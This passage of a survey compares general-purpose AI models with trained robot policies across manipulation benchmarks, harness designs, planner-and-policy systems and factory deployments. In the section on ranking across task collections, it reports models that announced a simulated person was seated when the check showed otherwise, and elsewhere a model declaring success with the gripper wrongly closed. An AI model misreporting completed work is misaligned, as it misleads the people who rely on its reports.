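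RoboDojo's average gives equal weight to five kinds of skill, and the success rates on them differ enormously:

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best public policy for this skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed scenes | 30.50% | 10.95% | 17.00% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 4.42% |

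GPT-6 Astra leads in two categories and trails in three. Its first place overall depends on the open-ended instructions, where the trained policies almost always fail. Without that category, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%.

One of those tasks is to complete an equation by picking up the right symbol. GPT-6 Astra did this in 40% of attempts, and none of the 40 policies ever did. In another task, based on a tile game, the robot has to play the tile that matches its opponent's. The best policy succeeded in 90% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none, although it selected the correct tile in at least one attempt. GPT-6 Astra built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. In one failure, the arm knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

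The comparison was not quite equal because the language models received a description of each task and its scoring stages, taken from RoboDojo's wiki, along with general advice such as using an idle wrist camera to inspect the work area. The researchers did not retest the public policies with this text. The text might help most where an instruction is open to interpretation, which is where GPT-6 Astra had its largest lead. GPT-5.5 received the same text and still failed almost everywhere, so the text alone is not enough. Testing GPT-6 Astra without it would show how much the text contributed.

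A smaller experiment tested whether the model notices and corrects its own errors. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes in which GPT-6 Astra had picked up the right object, and then interfered with its cameras or controls:

- With every image upside down, it succeeded in all eight scenes.
- With mirrored images, it succeeded in six.
- With the three coordinate axes reversed, it succeeded in four.
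- With a random error averaging 10 centimetres added to every movement, it succeeded in three.

In one scene with reversed axes, the model wrote that it must have confused forwards and backwards, because the wrist camera now showed the near edge of the table. It changed direction and eventually picked up the scissors. The notes show that the model used the result of one movement to choose the next. However, eight scenes are too few to rank the disturbances, and no robot policy was tested with the same disturbances.

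### Nine models on real arms

Simulators leave out many of the small faults of real machines, such as an arm that sags under its own weight. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models on a pair of real YAM arms. The six tasks, adapted from RoboDojo, were stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Some models ran at several speeds or reasoning levels, making 15 versions in all. Each version had 20 attempts per task, with at most 40 actions per attempt.

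The researchers gave credit for partial progress, and a model kept that credit even if it later undid the progress. In the safe task, for example, a model earned 25% for each of three objects it placed in the safe and the final 25% for closing the lid. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models in the test, graded the attempts from video.

Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%, 0.13 percentage points above Claude Opus 5.5. These scores come mostly from tasks the robot partly completed. An exception was stacking bowls, which the five stronger models completed in at least 70% of attempts and the four weaker ones in at most 25%.

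The two groups differed in how they handled the bowls. The gripper had to pinch the thin wall of a bowl, and its sensor then gave the same reading as when it had closed on nothing. The stronger models checked their grip by trying to lift the bowl. The weaker ones often misread the sensor and wasted actions trying to grasp a bowl they already held. They also missed more often. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol closed the gripper on nothing in 64% and 59% of their grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

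When a stronger model scored badly, it had usually made a mistake it could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table, bumping the safe shut too early, or squeezing the curved cap of the pen so that it shot out of reach.

### Speed, cost and the 54-day doubling time

Leet and colleagues also measured how long each completed subtask took and what the model's computation cost, including the time and money spent on failures:

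| Model | Subtasks per hour | Cost per subtask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 12.4 | $2.36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 14 | $0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.5 | $1.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ultrafast service | 54.4 | $4.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.5 | $1.22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.1 | $0.97 |

At GPT-6 Astra's ordinary rate, the four subtasks of the safe task would take nearly eight minutes and cost almost seven dollars. The highest speed rose 4.4-fold in 57 days, and the lowest cost fell 6.2-fold in 55 days. But different models set these two records, and the fastest model was also the most expensive. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the best score, was the slowest. It sometimes left the arms stretched out for so long while reasoning that one overheated.

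To measure progress, the researchers fitted an exponential curve to the scores of the models that set a new record when they came out, between July and October 2026:

score after t days = starting score × 2^(t/53.9)

The score doubled every 53.9 days. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for random variation between attempts, is 36.1 to 59.5 days. Leaving out one record-setting model at a time gives estimates from 44.3 to 61.1 days.

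Even if the curve describes those months well, it cannot continue for long. Starting from 48.4%, it reaches 97% after 54 days, and the maximum score is 100%. The real limit may be lower. The bottles were so far from the robot that its arms were almost fully stretched, and in 180 attempts across the nine models, it stood one bottle upright six times and never managed two. If scores on that task stay near zero, the average across all six tasks cannot exceed about 83%.

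The limit of 40 actions is another reason to expect the curve to flatten. Leet and colleagues found that models rarely got stuck and usually kept making progress until they ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo. A model that needs fewer actions per grasp therefore gets further. Once a model can fit a whole task into 40 actions, greater efficiency no longer raises its score, and the remaining failures are spills, drops and breakages that extra actions can't repair. Progress was fast in the summer and autumn of 2026, but the trend covers only about two doublings, which is too little to predict when these models will be reliable.

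Another experiment on YAM arms, summarised by Leet and colleagues, shows what models can do with more time. Jia and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra command the arms directly or write and run its own programs. It succeeded in at least 80% of attempts on seven of eight task versions, which included assembly, throwing at a target and folding a towel. An attempt could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the weaker models in the test with a 40-action limit, completed one of the assembly tasks on every attempt.

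### Five benchmarks and a test of exact geometry

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, compared GPT-6 Astra with robot policies on five benchmarks in October. The table gives its success rates beside those of a strong policy on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, tasks for two arms | 76.0% | 66.8% (OpenWAM-α) |
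| UniVTAC, tasks with touch sensors | 72.5% | 62.9% (FTP-1) |
| RoboDojo | 26.9% | 19.3% (DM0.5) |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered versions of LIBERO tasks | 83.5% | 85.5% (starVLA-π) |
| RoboCasa GR1, a humanoid with fingered hands | 19.0% | 60.5% (OpenWAM-α) |

The general-purpose model is ahead on three benchmarks, slightly behind on one and far behind on the one with fingered hands. Zhou and colleagues call these results zero-shot because the model's weights did not change, but the prompt included demonstrations as video frames, written steps and recorded robot movements. The model also received the cameras' positions and optical properties and, on UniVTAC, touch readings and exact depth maps. It therefore had more help than a strict zero-shot test allows, but much less than the robot policies, which had trained on robot demonstrations before the comparison.

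LIBERO-Plus changes the layout, lighting, camera position and other features of the LIBERO tasks. The rise from 5.5% in July to 83.5% in October was therefore on nearly the same problems, but the model, the harness and the prompt all changed in between. The demonstrations cannot account for most of the rise, because in a side experiment on four of the harder tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 47.5% of attempts with only the instruction and ordinary camera images.

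Zhou and colleagues then built a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, to test the model's apparent weakness. It uses familiar objects and simple instructions but requires geometrically exact movements. For example, the robot must turn a long bar to fit it through a narrow opening, or stand a book upright in a slot. Without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 4 of 36 scenes (11.1%) and failed every scene in seven of the nine task types. In the bar task, it approached and grasped the bar correctly but could not combine moving and turning it, so the bar stuck at the opening.

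Demonstrations raised this score to 50%. The model could evidently make many of these movements once it had an example to adapt. It still failed all four attempts at turning a package, putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer.

The results on a real two-armed robot followed a similar pattern, with five attempts per task:

| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration of a similar task |
|---|---|---|
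| Put a block in a bowl | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Grasp a mango beside a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fit a block into a tight cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pour objects from a cup into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap the fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The overall success rate rose from 40% to 80%. The mango was longer than the gripper could open, so the robot had to grasp it across its narrow side without hitting the peach. In one attempt at the tight cup, the model grasped the block well but then turned the wrist to the end of its range, which left no room for the next movement. Failures like this happen when the model chooses a movement that seems correct at the time but blocks a later one.

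### Hands, legs and fast movements

Most of these tests use arms with simple grippers, which take only a few numbers per arm to control. Supporting the claim that a general-purpose model can control any body requires results on bodies that are harder to control, and those results are much weaker. On RoboCasa GR1, the model had to arrange individual fingers around an object, and in one attempt the robot's hand accidentally pushed an open drawer towards its closed position.

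Legs are harder still to control. Berman and colleagues found that no model could make a simulated humanoid stand up from the floor. The models did better when they wrote a program to run the motors. The strongest Claude models wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, the full length of the test. Writing a program is also more practical, because general-purpose models are hundreds of times too slow to control legs directly in real time.

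GPT-6 Astra used the same approach to play a simulated piano with two robot hands. Its program sent 45 joint commands every 0.05 seconds, far faster than the model could have chosen them itself. Zhang and colleagues scored the playing from 0 to 1, counting both wrong and missing notes. After 32 practice attempts, the program scored 0.90 on a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", while a policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.89. On an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne, GPT-6 Astra's program reached only 0.60 after 150 attempts.

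The finished program also did poorly on some new music. It scored 0.90 on a C major scale it had not practised but 0.56 on a D major scale. The program improved through practice while the model's weights stayed fixed, so the piano test does not measure how well the model chooses each movement without preparation.

### How the harness changes the score

Adding a movable red cross to the harness raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten LIBERO tasks from 6% to 32%. The model could move the cross around the image from the gripper's camera to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. In the same experiments, depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made little difference. Berman and colleagues suggest that the useful information was too spread out in those images, while the cross gave the model the answer to a specific question.

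GPT-6 Astra seems to need such a tool less. In the side experiment by Zhou and colleagues, its success rate was 47.5% with ordinary images, 60% with a tool that gave the exact position of any point in the image, and 67.5% with a depth map. Each figure comes from 40 attempts, so even the largest difference could be due to chance.

Touch had a clearer effect. On five UniVTAC tasks, such as plugging in an HDMI cable, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14% of attempts with camera images alone. Adding images from the touch sensors raised this to 30%, and giving the measured forces as numbers in text raised it to 50%. With 100 attempts per condition, these gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. A general-purpose model can use touch without touch-specific training for the test, provided that the harness puts the readings into a form the model handles well.

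*Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the model choose from a short list of named actions, such as a small step to the left, a turn or closing the gripper, instead of writing coordinates. Software converts each action into the corresponding movement for each robot. With this harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts at putting one of five objects on a plate or in a bowl with a real arm. In the July tests, which included Gemini 3.1, no model exceeded 5.5%. The tasks differed, and those in *Show-Harness* were simple, but the size of the gap suggests that the earlier harness hid part of what the models could do.

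Chen and colleagues removed parts of the harness one at a time in the five tasks with a plate. The complete system succeeded in 96% of attempts. When the model no longer divided the task into stages, the rate fell to 60%, and the model often dragged objects towards the plate without lifting them. The rate was 72% without the software that detects an empty gripper and makes the model try again, and 74% when the model always had to plan several actions ahead. Reducing the step size from 2 centimetres to 1 raised success at stacking blocks and inserting pegs from 60% to 82%, with no change to the model.

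In the same harness, the model also relied heavily on being told what its commands do. When the researchers replaced the names of the six movement commands with arbitrary symbols but explained each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well as before. When they left out the explanations, it had to try each symbol and work out the effect from the camera images. It succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts, and only 23% of its guesses about the symbols were right. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a model will learn to use an unfamiliar body by experimenting. GPT-6 Astra's partial success with reversed axes suggests that a newer model might do better.

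Aggarwal and Welleck found little difference between their on-screen buttons and equivalent text commands. With the same models and operations, scores in the four competitions they entered differed by at most four percentage points, and each interface was ahead in two. One of their entries also shows that general-purpose models can already navigate well. In the contest where they came sixth, their agent stopped within three metres of its destination in 87.3% of attempts, compared with 90.7% for the best other entry.

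Demonstrations helped a great deal in experiments by Zhou and colleagues but lowered success rates in those by Zhang and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one demonstration of a RoboDojo task in a different layout, its success rate over 340 attempts fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% with a written description. Only the smaller drop could be chance. The form of the demonstration may partly explain the conflicting results. On five LIBERO-Plus tasks, Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of 64% without a demonstration, 46% with only the first and last images of one, and 86% with video frames, written steps and recorded movements together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may copy positions from the example that don't fit the new scene, but neither team tested this directly.

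Finally, a harness limits time or actions, and a generous limit can hide how slow a model is. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 28 minutes per RoboDojo attempt, more than ten times as long as a family of robot policies run for comparison.

### Rankings that change with the tasks

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models once on each of 182 manipulation tasks from 13 existing collections. Depending on the collection, the models chose movements, called ready-made skills or wrote code. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47.8% of the tasks, Gemini 4 Argon 44.0% and GPT-6 Astra 41.8%. The differences between these three could easily be due to chance, but the next model, Anthropic's Fable, was far behind at 24.7%.

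The order of the top two also depends on how the researchers combine the results. RoboTwin supplied 50 of the 182 tasks, and Opus 5.5 did especially well on it. If each collection of tasks counts equally, Gemini 4 Argon leads Opus 5.5 by 47.4% to 44.5%. A ranking from any one benchmark, including GPT-6 Astra's first place on RoboDojo, should therefore carry little weight when the scores are close.

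Good spatial judgement poorly predicted how well a model could control a robot. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 68.9% on questions about the position and direction of objects in images, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 69.4%, but Qwen-Max completed only 9.3% of the manipulation tasks.

Part of the difference lies in sequences of actions, where each step depends on the result of the last. CALVIN requires the robot to achieve five goals in a row, and Huang and colleagues gave each model ten of these sequences. Five models achieved the first goal in seven or eight sequences. GPT-6 Astra still achieved the third goal in seven, Opus 5.5 in four and Fable in none. DeepSeek's model once dropped a block and spent about ten turns retrieving it before starting on the next goal.

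The models can also report that they have finished a task when they have not. None of the ten models completed any of the eight tasks in which a simulated person had to sit down on something, such as a couch. In one of these tasks, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek's model each walked the person to the couch, gave the command to sit, reported that the person was seated and stopped, but the simulator's check found that the person was not sitting.

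## Comparisons of a single model with a two-part system

GPT-6 Astra often takes many seconds to choose a movement. A policy such as π0.5 is far faster, but it often fails at tasks it was not trained on. The main alternative to a single model is a two-part system, in which a slow general-purpose model decides what to do and a fast specialised policy moves the body. Researchers often call these parts System 2 and System 1, after the psychological distinction between slow and fast thinking.

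### What passes between the two parts

The simplest message is the name of a skill. Dong and colleagues trace this design to 2022, when language models began to choose from lists of pretrained skills. An instruction in ordinary words can describe many more actions than a fixed list.

In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, a reasoning model gives instructions to an action model, which is a VLA. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, receives the user's request and the camera images and divides the task into steps. It gives the action model the first step, checks the images to see whether the step is finished, and then either moves on or tries again. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) explains that the reasoning model calls the action model as a tool, just as it calls a web search. Developers can substitute another VLA or their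 own functions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the same division of work in the newer version, for tasks that last several minutes.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) compares the pair with the action model alone on eight long tasks, such as sorting rubbish, using two kinds of two-armed robot. The action model made up to 44% progress by itself, even though it wrote out its next step in words before moving. The pair often reached nearly 80%. DeepMind also tried an ordinary general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in place of the reasoning model:

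| Cause of a failed step | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model could not do the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

A better planner therefore halved the failures. But the action model is smaller than the reasoning model and trained mainly for movement, so its low score when used alone doesn't show that two models are better than one large model.

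The action model can matter more than the planner. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), scores on long tasks ranged from 47% to 58% across five planners from the Gemini 2.5 family, and from 7.5% to 52% across three versions of the action model.

Words can also be too vague. If three identical boxes stand on a table, "pick up the box" doesn't identify the right one. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMem*, let a 4-billion-parameter planner add a point in the camera image to its instruction. On six simulated tasks that required memory, the average success rate was 22.9% with words alone and 67.0% with points added. Longer descriptions, written to identify each target uniquely, reached only 24.6%, perhaps because the action model had trouble following them. Points brought no benefit when the robot had to arrange blocks of different colours, which words could already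 tell apart.

The planner can also pass the action model a vector, a list of numbers from inside the planner's network. Hu and colleagues cite SimpleMemVLA, which does this to give its action model information about earlier events. A vector can carry details that are hard to put into words, but people can't read it, and an action model that has learned one planner's vectors can't use another's without further training.

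Finally, the planner can send target positions. The robotics company Galbot tested this with several robot bodies (Galbot Team (2026), *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, code named GPT-as-Policy). In one test, Astra had to send a trained controller the full walking movements of a simulated humanoid, using 1,625 numbers per message. The robot failed all five attempts to cross an obstacle course. In other tests, Astra sent pretrained controllers only a walking speed and turning rate, or positions for the pelvis and wrists. It beat the best of three published reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks, although it received exact information from the simulator that a real robot would lack.

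### Correcting a policy's movements

Galbot's main comparison used robot arms. π0.5 proposed the next 50 commands, and Astra decided what to do with them. It could let the robot carry out the first few, up to 15, or replace them with between one and five gripper targets of its own. The team compared this pair with Astra alone and with π0.5 alone:

| Simulated test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra correcting π0.5 |
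|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten tasks for two arms | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, ten tasks for one arm | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa, simple tasks from π0.5's training | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| RoboCasa, multi-stage tasks from π0.5's training | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| RoboCasa, multi-stage tasks new to π0.5 | 4% | 56% | 36% |

Each RoboDojo and RoboLab figure comes from 50 trials and each RoboCasa figure from 25, except that π0.5's RoboDojo score comes from published results.

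On RoboDojo, the pair succeeded in 24 trials (48%) and Astra alone in 13, starting from the same scenes. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. π0.5 had been fine-tuned on these tasks and supplied 86% of the commands the pair carried out. The pair did much better at building a tower and folding clothes, while Astra alone did better at sorting objects into categories. The Galbot team deliberately chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 had low success rates, so the pair's 48% is a poor guide to performance on the full benchmark, where Zhang and colleagues measured 22.48% for Astra alone.

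RoboLab supplies no training data, so π0.5 relied on what it had learned from the DROID dataset. It succeeded in 18 of 50 trials, compared with 49 for Astra alone and 46 for the two together. The difference between 49 and 46 could be due to chance. Most of the tasks involved picking up the right object with one arm and putting it somewhere. Astra could already do this, and correcting an unsuitable proposal gave it no advantage.

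RoboCasa requires a robot to drive around a kitchen as well as use its arm. Astra and π0.5 together did at least as well as either model alone on tasks π0.5 had trained on, but Astra alone did best on new multi-stage tasks. Across 75 trials, the pair succeeded in 29 and Astra alone in 25, too small a difference to show which design is better.

A trained policy helped most with fingered hands. On ten tasks with simulated Sharpa hands, such as hanging up a mug, the average progress score out of 100 was 16.6 for Astra alone, 44.2 for π0.5 alone and 61.6 for the pair. Astra supplied only 12% of the pair's commands, mostly to recover from missed grasps, dropped objects and bad placements.

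Even the RoboDojo result depends on the harness. *RoboICL* (2026) describes a different interface that also gives Astra demonstrations in its prompt. With this interface, Astra alone scored 60.6 out of 100 for progress on the same ten tasks. In Galbot's tests, Astra alone scored 37.8 and the pair scored 62.6. Demonstrations in a prompt may therefore replace much of what π0.5 learned from demonstrations in training.

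### How supervision can make a policy worse

Galbot's pairing of Astra with π0.5 failed at some tasks that π0.5 sometimes completed alone. In ten trials of placing a mug at a coffee machine or washing lettuce, π0.5 alone succeeded five times. Astra failed all ten, both alone and with π0.5.

A supervisor helps only if it rescues more attempts than it spoils. Let s be the policy's own success rate, h the share of its successes that the supervisor spoils, and r the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues. The combined success rate is then:

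s(1 − h) + (1 − s)r

A supervisor that turns 10% of a policy's successes into failures and 40% of its failures into successes would lower a 90% success rate to 85% but raise a 20% rate to 50%. On RoboCasa's simple tasks, the two effects cancelled out. π0.5 succeeded in 13 trials with the supervisor and in 13 without it, but not the same 13.

Berman and colleagues at Anthropic found that a strong policy did worse under supervision. They had general-purpose models supervise MolmoAct, a VLA, on the 40 LIBERO tasks, with 200 trials for each model. A supervisor could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. Every model did far better as a supervisor than when it controlled the arm directly, but worse than MolmoAct did alone. The best supervisors recovered most of the performance that earlier ones had lost. Claude Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because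 it more often overrode movements that would have succeeded.

The researchers then added three tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, so s was zero and a supervisor could not make the results worse. Several models did better than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of its attempts. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the order of the models is uncertain. Mythos Preview's tendency to override the policy hurt it on familiar tasks but may have helped it here.

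Earlier Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about equally often on familiar and new tasks, so their acceptance did not depend on the policy's competence. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted fewer proposals on the new tasks. They often detected that the policy was failing but could not always correct it. These tests predate Astra, but Astra's failures with the mug and the lettuce suggest that the problem remains.

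### Choosing between stored skills and direct control

*Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) tested models that could use a library of 250 skills. About half of these skills moved the robot, using VLAs or ordinary programs. The others located objects or gave written advice. The test used 100 simulated tasks from LIBERO-Pro, which changes the wording, objects, goals and positions in LIBERO tasks.

Skills raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 11% to 63% and Claude Opus 5's from 44% to 64%. For Astra, being restricted to skills was a disadvantage:

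| How Astra could act | Success | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Its own movements only | 92% | 20.5 minutes |
| Stored skills only | 61% | 3.4 minutes |
| Its own movements or any skill | 85% | 18.1 minutes |
| Its own plan, with another model choosing small movements | 81% | 8.7 minutes |

All four general-purpose models in the test scored between 61% and 64% when they could use only skills. The skills apparently limited the result more than the model that chose them did. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 77% with a different set of ten skills, so a better set might have raised Astra's score too.

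When Astra was free to choose, it scored seven points lower than when it used only its own movements. Each condition had 100 tasks, so this gap could be due to chance. Having the choice also saved little time. The last condition in the table was a better compromise. Astra planned and handled mistakes, while a specialised model called Jev picked each direction and gripper command from a short list. This cut the time by 57% but lowered success by 11 points.

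### Tasks that require memory

RoboMME has 16 simulated tasks in which the current image doesn't contain everything the robot needs to know. A robot may have to find a cube after someone has covered it and swapped the covers, or repeat a movement from a video. Two teams used Astra on the same 800 test episodes, one using it as the whole policy and the other as a planner.

In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) kept the whole episode in Astra's context, sampling one image every 0.15 seconds of simulated time. Astra chose each gripper target, and the benchmark's software planned the path to it. Astra succeeded in 92.1% of episodes.

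Chen, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, used three parts. Astra received selected images and a written record of progress, and wrote an instruction, with an image coordinate where needed. A version of π0.5 trained on RoboMME carried it out. After every 16 steps, a smaller model judged whether the instruction was complete, and Astra usually had to act again only when it was. This system succeeded in 79.1% of episodes. The difference came largely from a few tasks:

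| Task | Astra alone | Astra, π0.5 and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 92% | 18% |
| Follow a demonstrated route with a stick | 94% | 58% |
| Press a button to stop a moving cube | 54% | 18% |
| Move a cube as demonstrated | 54% | 80% |

In the last task, Astra alone usually failed because it declared success with the gripper closed, although the benchmark required it to be open.

The policy limited the hierarchical system's performance. When RoboMME gave the same π0.5 policy correct instructions from the simulator, the policy succeeded in 84.1% of episodes. Even with a perfect planner, this system would therefore probably have scored lower than Astra alone.

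Jedlicki and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which the lower part could use the simulator's hidden information and Astra only had to choose a skill and point to an object. Astra initially succeeded in 77.8% of episodes. This rose to 92.3% after the team gave it more video frames on five tasks and corrected a misleading sentence in the prompt for a sixth. The higher rate almost equals Astra's score with direct control, so dividing the work need not lower success if the lower part is reliable and the planner receives the right information.

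The comparison is not controlled, because the two systems also differed in images, prompts and motion software. Jedlicki and colleagues also adjusted their set-up using the test episodes. In an earlier full run, Astra failed all 50 attempts at one task because it confused left and right in the mirrored camera view, and the team then explained the mirroring in the prompt. Astra's overall score in that earlier run works out at about 87%, still above the hierarchical system's.

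### When each design works best

Across these tests, Astra alone did best when the task was new to the available policy and the robot could move slowly with a simple gripper. Astra paired with the policy did best when the policy had trained on similar tasks but still made mistakes that Astra could correct. A policy that already succeeds nearly every time is often better used without Astra.

Specialised policies still do better at sustained finger movements. When Galbot's team had Astra rotate a cylinder held in a robot hand, it kept the cylinder close to the target angle 0.5% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Astra could often hold an object securely, but struggled to release some fingers and reposition them while the others supported it.

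The two-part design is also faster, provided the planner doesn't have to approve every movement. Chen and colleagues' system made 3.6 calls to Astra per episode, compared with 9.5 for Astra alone, which took 18 seconds per call. On RoboDojo, Galbot's two-part system used 45% fewer tokens than Astra alone. But on RoboCasa it made more requests than Astra alone, because Astra had to review π0.5's proposals even when it accepted them.

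A two-part system can also be too slow. Chen and colleagues paused the simulator while Astra computed its reply. Without the pause, π0.5 used up the time limit in most episodes before Astra replied. A smaller planner is one solution. The 4-billion-parameter planner of Hu and colleagues replies in about 0.8 seconds, and their system succeeded in 70.1% of RoboMME episodes. Unlike Astra, this planner needed training on the benchmark's demonstrations.

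### Whether two parts can count as one model

π0 already has two parts, an image-and-text model and an action head, yet researchers treat it as one model. They train the parts together, and the action head uses vectors from inside the larger part. A practical test is whether engineers can replace one part without retraining the other. They can't do this with π0. They can with Gemini Robotics, where DeepMind replaced the reasoning model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it consists of two models even though one company built both.

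Dong and colleagues classify the parts by their role instead. In their scheme, a VLA is the agent's main model if it makes the high-level decisions, and a tool if another model calls it. The same VLA can be either. The scheme is useful for describing an agent, but it doesn't show whether one set of weights can produce actions for many bodies.

Whether a model can be shared across robot bodies needs a separate answer for each part of the system. Gemini Robotics 2 uses one action model for humanoids and other two-armed robots, so it shares the part that produces movements as well as the part that plans. Galbot's experiments kept the same decision-maker, Astra, throughout, but used differently trained versions of π0.5 for RoboDojo, RoboLab, RoboCasa and the fingered hands. Those experiments support sharing one decision-maker across bodies, but each setting still needed its own action model.

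None of these studies trained the same two parts both together and separately on the same data. Such an experiment would show whether joint training improves the robot's performance enough to justify losing the ability to replace either part on its own.

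## Reliability, accidents and safeguards on real robots

A laboratory test may end after 20 attempts, while a factory robot repeats its task thousands of times near people and expensive machinery. By late 2026, several companies had deployed models intended for many kinds of robot. The companies' reports describe real jobs but contain far fewer measurements than the laboratory tests.

### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

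The most widely reported figure is a 96% success rate, which 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives for Gemini Robotics 2.5 and Gemini Robotics ER working together. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots used the two models on active lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where they picked metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

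DeepMind published the 96% figure for a proof of concept with its partners. It did not disclose how long the task lasted, how many attempts the robots made, how fast the line moved or how often workers stepped in. The figure could therefore cover a single afternoon or a month of shifts. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) cites Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that the robots' performance improved considerably after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly on the real line.

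If each bracket counts as one attempt, a 96% success rate means 40 failures per 1,000 brackets. At a pace of one bracket every 30 seconds, which is only an assumption, the robot would fail about every 12 minutes. But an attempt might instead mean filling a whole container, which fails if any of its brackets goes wrong. The rate per bracket would then be much better:

| What 96% refers to | Success per bracket | Failures per 1,000 brackets |
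|---|---|---|
| One bracket | 96% | 40 |
| A container of 5 brackets | 99.2% | 8 |
| A container of 10 brackets | 99.6% | 4 |

The number of attempts also matters. If the robots succeeded 48 times out of 50, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 135 per 1,000 attempts. If they succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 30 and 54.

Failures also differ in severity. A robot that drops a bracket back into the bin and tries again loses a few seconds, while a wrong bracket in a container may go unnoticed until someone tries to fit it to a car. A factory manager would need to know how many failures the robot corrected, how many a person corrected and how many nobody caught.

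### Wheel loaders, kitchens and factory machines

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wider range of machines. In October, the company opened a service that lets customers upload demonstrations, fine-tune one of its models and run the result over the internet. A customer in Utah, Actor, uses one of the company's models to drive a wheel loader that loads material into a dump truck during commercial work. Another customer, Almond, has a two-armed robot that smooths the edges of spacers used to build robots of the same type.

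The evidence consists of short videos and descriptions from the company and its customers, without success rates or hours of operation. Almond obtained its model after four days of repeated training and testing. Actor's loader had no operator inside, but someone could have supervised it from elsewhere or taken over by remote control.

Physical Intelligence acknowledges that each job took a lot of work. Customers collected demonstrations, trained a model, tried it on the robot and used its failures to decide what to record next. Each job had its own problems, such as a garment that arrived inside out or an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop.

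Pittsburgh-based Skild AI sells software for other companies' robots and calls it a universal brain. Tutova (2026) reports in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* that the software runs hundreds of factory machines and brought in about $30 million in under six months of 2025. These figures show that customers are willing to pay, but they don't measure how long a machine works without a fault, how much tuning it needed or how often a worker has to help it. The article is not an independent test of the robots, since Tutova wrote it as an outside contributor and appears in its photograph with Skild co-founder Abhinav Gupta.

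In these deployments, the same company's pretrained models could serve as a starting point for both a wheel loader and a two-armed robot, which have very different controls. Four days is also a short time to get a robot doing a useful job. But if every customer fine-tunes its own copy, the robots end up with different weights. This supports a weaker claim than that one fixed set of weights can control them all.

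The reports don't establish that sharing caused the success, because nobody reports training a second model for the same job without data from other robots. Actor might have done as well with a network trained only on wheel loaders. The published jobs may also be better than typical, since companies show the ones that went well.

### Damage during a test of GPT-6 Astra

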